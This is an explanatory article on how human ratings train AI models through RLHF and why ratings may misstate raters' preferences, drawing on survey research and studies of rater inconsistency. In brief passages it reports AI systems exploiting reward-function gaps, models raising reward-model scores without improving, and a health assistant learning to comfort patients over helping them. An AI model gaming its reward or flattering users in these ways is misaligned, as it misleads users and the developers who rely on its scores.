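# Human feedback as survey data: when ratings of AI answers misstate what raters prefer

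## How are people asked to rate AI answers, and why is that a survey?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their output. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer gathers many thousands of these judgments, trains a second model to predict them, and adjusts the original model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that followed instructions.

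Developers turned to human judgments because they could not write down what they wanted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores behavior, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that reward functions are hard to specify for a household robot, for example, and that systems exploit the gaps in them, such as by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. A reward function for helpful answers would be even harder to write. Asking people avoids having to write one, but it makes the training depend on what people report when asked, which can differ from what they prefer. Survey researchers have studied that difference for decades.

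### One rating task

AI papers call the people who rate answers annotators, labelers or raters. Their task is easiest to see in a dataset whose instructions are public, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The chip maker NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons for it from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

The rater sees a conversation between a user and an assistant, and two candidate replies to the user's last message, each from a different model. The average conversation has about 2,600 characters and the average reply about 1,700, so the rater has roughly a thousand words to read before choosing. The rater first checks for reasons to skip the task, such as private data or a request for medical advice. If there are none, the rater scores each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness,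 and writes 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score. The rater then compares the replies on a six-option scale that runs from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, with no option for a tie. A seventh option is for cases where neither response is valid. The rater explains the choice in a sentence or two. Raters may use a search engine but not a chatbot, and three to five of them do each task independently.

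Other tasks take much less work. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is, and the rater has to pick which of two models' answers they prefer. One model gives only a name, Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that this was true at its last update, and advises the user to check recent sources because political positions change.

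Raters are paid for this work, and their pay varies widely. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada. Mercor, a firm that recruits experts for AI developers, puts its average pay at $105 an hour in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Its "generalists", whose work includes looking for errors in AI search results, get $50 an hour.

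Time limits are harder to document because raters sign non-disclosure agreements. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes one freelancer, under a changed name, whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. This is only one person's account, but it fits what the reporter Josh Dzieza heard from more than 30 platform workers. According to Infobae, nearly all of them described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay.

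### From a choice to a trained model

A rater's choice passes through three stages before it affects a model's behavior: collection, the reward model and training. The InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), set the pattern. It hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. For the collection stage, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the method yields data quickly. The set covered 33,000 prompts.

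In the second stage the developer trains a reward model, a model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Nobody observes that number directly. The developer infers it from the comparisons, with the help of an assumption about how scores produce choices, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 for answer A raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula by giving each answer a positive strength p and setting the chance that A wins to A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing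 the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives the formula above. Chess ratings use the same principle. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method on short video clips of simulated behavior, compares the difference between two scores to the difference in Elo points that predicts which of two players will win.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scored the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scored the chosen answer 2 points lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and the next adjustment narrows the gap between the scores. In time, further adjustments put the chosen answer ahead.

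This process loses some of what a rater thought. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula contains only the difference between scores, so the data cannot determine their absolute level, and adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the answers their contractors had written. Strength of preference is often lost too. Lambert notes in the online version of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that projects which collected answers on an eight-point scale still reduced them to "A" or "B" for training. The formula also has no term for the reason behind a choice, so better facts, a friendlier tone and an accidental click all count as evidence about the same r.

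In the third stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward the answers with high scores. No rater takes part in this stage. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and raise its score without improving. Newer methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

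The procedure worked by the standard of its own raters, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). Ouyang and colleagues found about the same preference among raters who had contributed no training data. Two training raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would not produce these figures, so the ratings carried a signal. Ouyang and colleagues interpreted it as the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

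### What human ratings are used for in 2026

Developers no longer need human ratings for every kind of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming, they can reward the model for passing the check. Elsewhere, they can have another AI model compare answers. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use no human data and rely on AI feedback or on reward models trained by others, because human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars and requires highly detailed instructions and work through data vendors.

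Developers still hire people to rate answers that no program can check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, with its pace and plot, and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept hiring human specialists even though they had the world's strongest models to do the rating. Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The work has also become more specialized and better paid. One Mercor listing in the CBS News report offers psychiatry experts up to $350 an hour to design clinical scenarios and evaluate model outputs against evidence-based standards. Ordinary users also supply judgments when a chatbot shows them two replies side by side or a thumbs-up button. Lambert writes that whether a developer trains on those clicks or only uses them to compare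 models depends on the application.

Job listings show that the laboratories still buy human judgment, but they give little indication of how much of the final reward comes from it. Lambert describes the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. The questions about human answers still apply when an AI judge makes the comparisons, because the judge was trained on text and labels that people produced. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, cite experiments in which such models showed some of the same response biases as people.

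### Four steps to an answer

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that collecting labels for AI is a form of survey research and that AI developers should borrow its methods. Labeling looks like a web survey, in that a person reads a question on a web page and clicks one of a set of options, but their argument rests on how people arrive at an answer. Survey methodologists divide this process into four steps. The respondent understands the question and the options (comprehension), searches memory for relevant information (retrieval), combines the results into a judgment (integration) and chooses the option that best fits that judgment (mapping). Respondents can go back and forth between the steps, and errors can occur at each one.

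When raters are asked to pick the more helpful answer to the question about the South African president, comprehension fails if they read "helpful" as "brief and direct" but the developer meant "correct". Raters also have to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own data, because their raters had not written most of the prompts and could only infer the user's intention from the text.

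Retrieval fails if the rater remembers the wrong president. Zuma left office in 2018, so a rater who stopped following the news before then would think the short answer was correct and like that it didn't hedge. A search would settle the question, but the rater may not be paid for the time it takes.

At the integration step, the rater has to weigh the correct name against the unrequested advice about checking sources. Many prompts involve far more than two considerations, and sometimes the judgment is too hard to make. Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an output contained violent content.

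Mapping is the step in which a rater converts an opinion into a point on the scale. NVIDIA's task offers six options and no tie, so a rater who finds two replies equally good must still favor one. Raters' habits in using a scale also matter. Wang and colleagues found that the final verdicts on general, scientific and coding tasks clustered at "better" for one reply or the other, while those on multilingual tasks clustered around a tie. Scale AI managed the raters for the first three kinds of task, and a firm called Translated managed those for the multilingual tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor teaches its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts, but easier prompts in the multilingual set could also explain the pattern.

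Going through the full sequence takes effort, and people try to save effort by giving an answer that is good enough to move on, without doing the work the question needs. Survey researchers call this satisficing. A satisficing respondent might take the first acceptable option or consult only the most recent memory. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which respondents did not look at every option, and other studies in which they skipped instructions and left definitions unopened, especially when they thought they already knew what a term meant. Respondents who satisfice more strongly give identical answers down whole columns of questions. Some learn that answering "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no".

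Raters face similar temptations. In NVIDIA's task, a rater who flags a prompt as invalid skips ten scores and several paragraphs of writing. How tempting that is must depend on whether the rater is paid by the task or by the hour. The written justifications discourage shortcuts because they are hard to write without reading the replies, unless the rater has a chatbot write them. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software partly for this reason, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some of them using AI for their critiques.

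### Where the comparison with surveys stops

Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that rating AI answers differs from taking a survey. Survey respondents usually answer many different questions once, and stop when the questions run out. A rater answers the same question about one pair of texts after another, often until they choose to stop, so they may improve with practice or get bored. Surveys mostly collect facts about respondents that only they can report, such as their income or vote, whereas raters judge texts. The South African question has a correct answer, so a developer who wants accuracy can check the rater against it. But "which reply do you prefer?" is a question about the rater, and Eckman and colleagues expect this kind of feedback to behave like opinion polling, where respondents often form their views on the spot.

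Pollsters and developers also have different purposes. A pollster wants to estimate a proportion, such as the share of adults without health insurance, and needs a sample that mirrors the population on that question. A developer wants to predict judgments of replies that nobody has rated, so patterns across thousands of comparisons matter more than any one result, such as the share of people who prefer a particular reply about South Africa. Each pair of replies therefore does not need a representative panel, but some mistakes can do more damage. A badly worded poll question spoils one percentage. A reward model is trained to find patterns, so it may learn a habit that many raters share and apply it to every new answer.

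Surveys and AI rating tasks both need accurate answers and a suitable range of people to give them. Developers seldom draw raters at random from any population. On the InstructGPT rating team, 22% were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. That mix could well affect judgments about what is offensive, though it need not affect whether raters spot an arithmetic mistake.

Eckman and colleagues offer most of their lessons from survey research as hypotheses, and how far these carry over has to be tested. They report one direct test, in which Kern and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned tweet labelers to different screen layouts. Putting "hate speech" and "offensive language" on separate screens led labelers to apply the labels to more tweets, as survey findings on list questions would predict. Models trained on the split-screen labels also did better on several measures. Because the labelers classified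 tweets rather than comparing chatbot answers, the experiment supports the analogy but doesn't establish that it holds for RLHF.

### Random and systematic error

Some failures at the four steps do more damage than others. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B, but a random 20% of all raters report the opposite of what they prefer because they misread the scale or clicked in haste. A keeps four fifths of its supporters (44% of all raters) and gains a fifth of B's (9%), so it still wins with 53%.

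Suppose instead that only A's supporters make mistakes, and 20% of them choose B because it is longer. A again keeps 44% of the vote but gains none from B's supporters, so it loses by 44 to 56. The answer that fewer raters prefer now wins, even though only 11 raters in a hundred gave a false answer, compared with 20 in the first case.

The first kind of error is random, with no consistent direction, so more data helps. Ten raters would often fail to reveal a true majority of 53%, but ten thousand almost certainly would. The second kind is systematic, so even ten thousand raters would pick the wrong winner. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the 55% that A would get if raters answered honestly corresponds to a lead of 0.20. Random flipping shrinks that lead to 0.12. A still ranks first, but the developer needs nearly three times as many comparisons to detect the lead with the same confidence. The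 systematic error turns the lead into a deficit of 0.24.

RLHF has allowed for random error from early on. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability of a choice never rises above 95%, however far apart the scores are. A constant like this cannot correct for a preference for length, because the size of that error depends on which answer is longer and by how much.

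In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say that disagreement among raters is mostly random when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views stay stable over time and across contexts, and the task records those views without distortion. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly where one answer is clearly better. They are more doubtful about questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where some raters may have no settled preference.

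## What counts as a person's true preference about an AI answer?

The arithmetic of flipped votes assumed that every rater had a preference that someone could compare with the vote. In practice, a developer sees only the vote. To call a vote an error, the developer needs another measure of what the rater prefers, and the available measures can give different results.

Suppose a woman notices, two days after a long flight, that one of her calves is swollen and sore. She asks a chatbot whether she has pulled a muscle, and it shows her two replies and asks which she prefers. The first tells her to rest, because a blood clot would have made both legs swell. The second tells her that she may have a clot and should see a doctor today. She clicks on the first, but its claim about clots is false. A clot in a deep vein usually affects one leg, and it can kill if it travels to the lungs.

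### Four standards for one click

If a pollster had asked the rater a month earlier whether she wanted medical answers to be accurate or comforting, she would probably have said accurate. By that standard, her click is a mistake. General statements are easy to collect, but they leave out tradeoffs. She may want accuracy and still be tired of chatbots that send people to a doctor for every ache, and the pollster's question doesn't show how many needless visits she would accept for the sake of accuracy.

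Another standard treats the rater's click as the true preference. Economists call preferences inferred from choices revealed preferences, and RLHF uses this standard by default. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, the justification for giving each answer a single score goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They proved that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions, one number per option can represent them. For example, the person must be able to rank any two options, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert thinks that raters meet essentially none of the conditions, because their preferences drift, depend on context and can be circular. Those conditions are strict for a method that only needs to predict how often people choose one answer over another, and the Bradley-Terry formula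 allows some inconsistency.

Lambert also cites the economist Amartya Sen's objection that choices and preferences differ. The woman with the swollen calf wants to know what is wrong with her leg. She chose the first reply partly because she believed its false claim about clots, so her click reflects both what she wants and a mistaken belief.

If she knew the truth about clots, she would choose the second reply. This is the informed standard, and philosophers often add that the person should have time to reflect. Even a nurse who knows all about clots might flinch from bad news at midnight and regret it the next morning. Lambert mentions the economist Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences, and takes it as a reason to suspect that preferences may be impossible to measure. The informed standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe a choice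 the rater never made. The developer has to guess it, which creates an opportunity to replace the rater's wishes with the developer's own.

The last standard is what she endorses after living with the result, which a developer could learn by asking her again in a month. If the doctor found a clot, she will be glad of the second reply. If it was a strain, she may be glad of the first because it spared her an evening in an emergency room, even though its claim about clots was just as false. Asking more people doesn't fix this. If nine in ten such cases were strains, up to nine in ten users might favor the false reply in hindsight. The comparison data would then show a large majority for it, because each comparison counts once, whether the user who followed the rejected reply wasted an evening or nearly died.

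Ghafouri and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which a health assistant could learn to tell patients what comforts them in the moment instead of what helps them over time. For the claim about clots, the informed standard is the best of the four, because the click and the informed choice differ only over a fact that a doctor can check. If both replies had been accurate and one was just gentler, the developer would have much less reason to overrule the click.

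### Answers from people without opinions

All four standards assume that there is a preference to find. The political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on this in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If every respondent either held a fixed view or tossed a coin, that result would mean that 30% held a view and 70% tossed a coin.

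Answers can also differ because people change their minds, so Converse compared answers from three rounds of interviews. If opinions had been drifting, the second answer should have predicted the third better than the first did, because it was more recent. The two predicted it about equally well. For a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, a model in which people either held a fixed opinion or answered at random fit the data almost perfectly. The model fit the other questions less well, and Converse allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds.

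Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. According to survey research cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Paid raters have another reason, since they may have to choose something to finish the task.

The best-known reply to Converse is Christopher Achen's 1975 argument, which Zaller and Feldman (1987) recount in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*. Achen argued that people's attitudes are overwhelmingly stable and only look unstable because language is vague, so respondents have trouble working out what a question means and interpret it differently each time. If he is right, a developer whose raters waver over which reply is "more helpful" should rewrite the question before concluding that the raters have no view.

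Converse found that respondents who had brought up an issue on their own elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on that issue. Their answers were almost as stable as party loyalty, the steadiest attitude he measured. The same wording worked well for these people, which suggests that wording alone doesn't explain why other people's answers were unstable. It may still be part of the explanation, because people who care about an issue may also be better at guessing what a vague question means.

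### Preferences made on the spot

Zaller and Feldman thought both explanations were incomplete. Nobody had said what it meant to have a settled attitude or what the "measurement error" in Achen's account consisted of, even though that error seemed to account for two thirds or more of the variation in typical answers. They proposed that people hold a mix of partly inconsistent ideas about an issue, called considerations, and build an answer from them when asked.

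Zaller and Feldman looked for these considerations in a survey that reached 457 Americans in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. It covered three issues, one of which was whether government should guarantee everyone a standard of living. Half the respondents said what came to mind before they answered each question, and the other half explained their thinking afterwards. Almost all of those who spoke first said something substantive, including the least informed. Over the two interviews, about two thirds of respondents gave at least one reason on each side of an issue. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the public consists of people with fixed beliefs and people who answer at random. However, people can invent reasons when an interviewer asks for them. Answers in this survey were also unusually stable, so it contained little of the wavering that Zaller and Feldman wanted to explain.

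They developed the idea into a general theory in 1992. *Do Surveys Provide Representative or Whimsical Assessments of the Economy*, by Palmer and Duch, says that most people answer from whatever ideas happen to be "at the top of their heads". Zaller's book of the same year describes this as sampling, in which a person draws on some of their considerations and a different draw can produce a different answer. The woman with the swollen calf might think that the first reply sounds calm, that chatbots always recommend a doctor and that her uncle once had a clot. If she thinks of her uncle first, she chooses the second reply.

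If the theory is right, changing which considerations people think of should change their answers in a predictable direction. Zaller (1990) tested this in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* by framing policy questions in different ways, and support shifted on two of the four issues. On the other two, opinions may have been firm enough to withstand the change of frame, or the frames may have been weak.

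Psychologists reached a similar view from experiments with gambles. A 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $90 are both worth $9 on average. People tend to choose the safer bet when they have to pick one, yet many put a higher price on the long shot. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes this reversal mainly to the overpricing of long shots. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one focus more on the amount they could win.

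Such a person might give the same two conflicting answers every week, so the conflict needn't come from carelessness or indecision. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks of preferences, "in what sense do they exist?" if equally legitimate ways of asking put the options in a different order. The same conflict could arise in NVIDIA's rating task, where raters both score each reply and compare the two. If a rater scored one reply higher for helpfulness but then chose the other, the developer would have two conflicting preferences and no neutral way to pick between them.

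Constructed preferences are still not arbitrary. If one reply is more accurate, clearer and kinder than the other, raters will prefer it whichever quality they think of first. When these qualities conflict, such as when the kinder reply is wrong, the preference can depend on which one comes to mind first.

### A taxonomy of ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF. They write a rater's underlying preference about an item as θ, which can be 1 or 0 for the two options or ∅ for no preference. The developer never sees θ, only r(x, c), the rater's response to item x under conditions c, such as the wording, the order of the replies and the timing. A single response could depend as much on c as on θ, so the developer needs to vary the conditions and check whether the response stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, each with its own treatment.

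A non-attitude is a response from a rater who has no preference, as when one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One recommendation is to exclude such responses or give them less weight. Suppose 40 raters in a hundred prefer A, none prefer B, and the other 60 choose at random. A wins by about 70 to 30, the same result as if 30 raters preferred B. A developer who tried to respect minority tastes could then train a model to satisfy a preference for B that no rater holds.

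A constructed preference comes from a rater who has relevant considerations but no settled way of weighing them. Their example is a neutral reply to a user who asks whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater can find balanced one day and evasive the next. For such preferences, they advise asking more carefully and being slow to generalize. They accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, equivalent to a score difference of 1.10 in the Bradley-Terry formula. They object to training on choices that vary with the wording or the order of the replies, since a model shouldn't learn from either.

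Confusion about the task or careless reading can also produce a response. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a measurement artifact and give the example of a high score for a reply that only repeats the user's words. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters. The fourth type, a genuine preference, stays stable over time and across wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do. Developers can train on it directly. Conflicts between genuine preferences are real disagreements, so it makes sense to use methods that represent several groups instead of averaging them.

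### Can non-attitudes and constructed preferences be told apart?

The advice depends on telling non-attitudes from constructed preferences, because the developer should discard one and may keep the other. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect a non-attitude when a rater answers the same item differently at different times, and a constructed preference when the answers differ between two wordings of the same request. But a rater who answers at random would give different answers in both tests, and so could one whose answer depends on what comes to mind. The notation doesn't separate the two types either, since it has a symbol for having no preference but none for having a half-formed one.

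Ghafouri and colleagues relied on an item's content to classify real inconsistencies. If no one could plausibly have a preference about the item, as with a greeting, they leaned toward calling the response a non-attitude. If the item raised considerations that could conflict, they leaned toward a constructed preference. They report that every inconsistency on greetings and similar small talk was a non-attitude, and they offer the strong link between content and type as evidence that the categories are meaningful. This evidence is weak because they had used the content to help decide the type. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look identical in a person's behavior.

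The content rule also departs from Converse, whose non-attitudes concerned serious political questions on which some respondents had firm views and others had none. Under the rule, the random answers to his question about government and private business would probably count as constructed preferences. But whether someone has an opinion depends on the person as well as the topic. Even with the greeting, the rater may have thought the reply was fine every time and had no idea what number "fine" should be, which would make the differing ratings a measurement artifact.

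A better test would change what the rater is thinking about. If raters read a sentence about the dangers of clots before comparing the replies, those who construct their preferences should move toward the second reply, while those who choose at random should stay at 50–50. This could separate groups of raters but not classify a single response. Until someone runs such tests on rating tasks, developers would do better to treat both types as one category of unstable responses and give less weight to the more unstable ones.

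Statisticians could object that a richer model of error, with separate parameters for each rater and each item, would make the categories unnecessary. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no parameter distinguishes a response that contains no information from one that is informative only under a particular wording. Their argument is the stronger one for artifacts, since a confusing screen needs a redesign. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by their consistency produces a better reward model.

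### Whose judgment is the rater giving?

Repeating a question cannot reveal that a rater consistently interprets it differently from the developer. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, one of the readings that Ghafouri and colleagues mention, might choose the reassuring reply about the calf every time. That choice would reflect a genuine preference about comfort, but whether it is also an error depends on what the developer wanted from the rater.

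Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters answer as the designers would if they had time. He places InstructGPT here because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened candidate raters partly by how often the candidates agreed with them, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Under this model, a rater who chooses the reassuring reply makes an error if the designers put accuracy first, and the designers are free to overrule the choice. The same choice would be correct if they had decided that their assistant must never alarm anyone.

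In the second role, raters provide evidence, which may be about a fact, such as whether clots swell one leg or two. In that case, choosing the reassuring reply is wrong whatever the designers think, and the developer should hire people with medical knowledge. Coyne recommends this role for checking medication doses. Raters can also provide evidence about what a community believes or likes. If the question is which reply most people would find more comforting, choosing the reassuring one is probably right.

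In the third role, raters have authority because of whom they represent, much like a small legislature. Coyne thinks this suits political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or decline to answer. A rater can be outvoted, but no outside standard makes the vote mistaken. He doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. The raters must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must agree to accept their decisions. He also allows for limits on what they may decide, and it would be reasonable to apply one to a false claim about blood clots.

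Each role needs a different check. Agreement between raters is a good sign when they are all trying to match the designers or establish a fact, but it is a poor test when they represent a public that disagrees. Coyne regards extension and authority as incompatible, because a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the designers can't then claim that the rest represent the public. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, which people obey both because it tends to find the truth and because of how the court selected it.

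Developers seldom tell raters whether their role is to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. Coyne cites InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves raters to guess. He suggests that this guessing partly explains why raters often disagree, but he does not test this.

Coyne proposes splitting each judgment into parts and assigning a role to each. For the swollen calf, doctors could check the claim about clots and the designers could decide the tone. A representative panel might decide how many needless visits to a doctor are worth one clot caught in time, since that question has no purely medical answer. Someone still has to decide how much each part counts toward the final reward, and Coyne admits that this raises the same question about roles again.

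Dividing raters by role also narrows the problem of missing preferences. A doctor checking the claim about clots needs knowledge, not a preference, and a contractor applying the designers' policy only has to understand it. Misreading the screen spoils a rating in any role, but non-attitudes do the most harm when raters speak for themselves or for the public, because the developer then treats an arbitrary answer as somebody's preference.

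## Do raters give the same answer when asked twice?

A rater with a settled preference should give roughly the same answer when asked the same question again. Most RLHF datasets can't show whether this happens, because developers seldom pay one person to judge the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched for repeats in two datasets that record who gave each score.

One dataset was PRISM, the source of the question about the South African president. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show raters the number. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). Its raters, all based in the United States,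 scored how harmful users' requests were on a scale from 0 to 100 and did not judge any AI answers.

### Similar prompts with different scores

To find repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They set the cutoff for a repeat at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

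By that rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The "Hello" exchange that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 came from PRISM. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns.

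Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in raters' scores, a measure of their typical size. Any dataset will have many shifts that reach a threshold set this way. Suppose a rater always thinks a reply deserves 70, but the scores they give with the slider vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds fall between 60 and 80. Two of those scores will differ by at least 15 points 29% of the time, even though the rater's opinion never changed.

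This inconsistency matters less when raters compare replies. If a rater thinks one reply deserves 30 points more than another, inconsistency of this size will reverse their order less than 2% of the time, but that rises to 24% if the gap is only 10 points. RLHF usually trains on which reply the rater chose, so inconsistent scoring does harm mainly when two replies deserve similar scores.

### What the PRISM numbers count

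The PRISM result depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The 683 pairs were near-duplicates. A wider search in an appendix, using the same 0.9 cutoff, found 43,933 pairs, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. That share stayed between 54% and 55% whether the cutoff was 0.6 or 1. If the inconsistent pairs came from raters failing to repeat their own answers, closer matches should have produced closer scores.

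A likely explanation is that the wider search compared different replies to the same prompt. PRISM raters scored replies from up to four models to each opening prompt, and the task was meant to collect different scores for different replies. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and they conclude that inconsistency is routine. That figure is close to the wider search's result and far from 19.9%, so it probably also comes from comparing different replies.

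Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent near-duplicates involved replies with identical text. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed these to 44 in which the same model had written both replies. The two scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. In one of the non-attitude cases, a rater gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache.

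The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but all 44 were included because their scores conflicted, so the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general. The 25 are less than 4% of all 683 near-duplicate pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

Some of the 44 may not be retests, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as ratings from separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed the rater two replies from the same model side by side, and a model sometimes writes the same thing twice. A rater who saw two copies of "You're welcome!" on one screen might have marked one down for adding nothing.

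### Seven pairs of requests

All 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and 90 to 100 people rated each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues expected the two prompts to get different scores in four of the pairs. For example, one prompt asks what makes children under 12 trust a stranger online, and its partner asks the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. The researchers thought the first should score higher because younger children are more vulnerable.

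A rater who agreed and scored the first request 20 points higher would still count toward the 35.7% of pairs classed as inconsistent. The breakdown in the appendix suggests that about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs also had a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction. Without them, the share falls to about 20%. Using a stricter count, Ghafouri and colleagues found strong inconsistency in 78 observations (11.6%). Of these, 47 were gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests, and 31 were gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction.

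The three equivalent pairs come closest to a retest. In one, two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs both averaged 6 points, and 89% of raters scored them within 15 points of each other. Both averages were near the bottom of the scale, which left little room to disagree. In another, about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual shifts canceled out, as random error would, leaving averages of 48 and 49.

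The reactor requests got average scores of 80 and 65. Here the shifts didn't cancel out, so the raters as a group saw a difference. Perhaps "maximize reactor power output" sounded like an engineering goal to some of them. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may have had a reason to disagree. The rater who scored the requests at 100 and 0 was an extreme case, since 58% of raters scored the two within 15 points of each other.

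Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own survey of 15 people to see whether the effect extended beyond the two datasets. Two participants (about 13%) gave equivalent texts scores at least 15 points apart.

### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms is biased in one direction, so averaging would not remove it. They split the raters at the median of an "inconsistency ratio" and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

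The ratio is based on prompts that share a theme, not on repeated questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they divided how much the rater's scores varied within the theme by how much that rater's scores varied within random sets of the same number of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the scores within a theme are about as scattered as scores for unrelated prompts.

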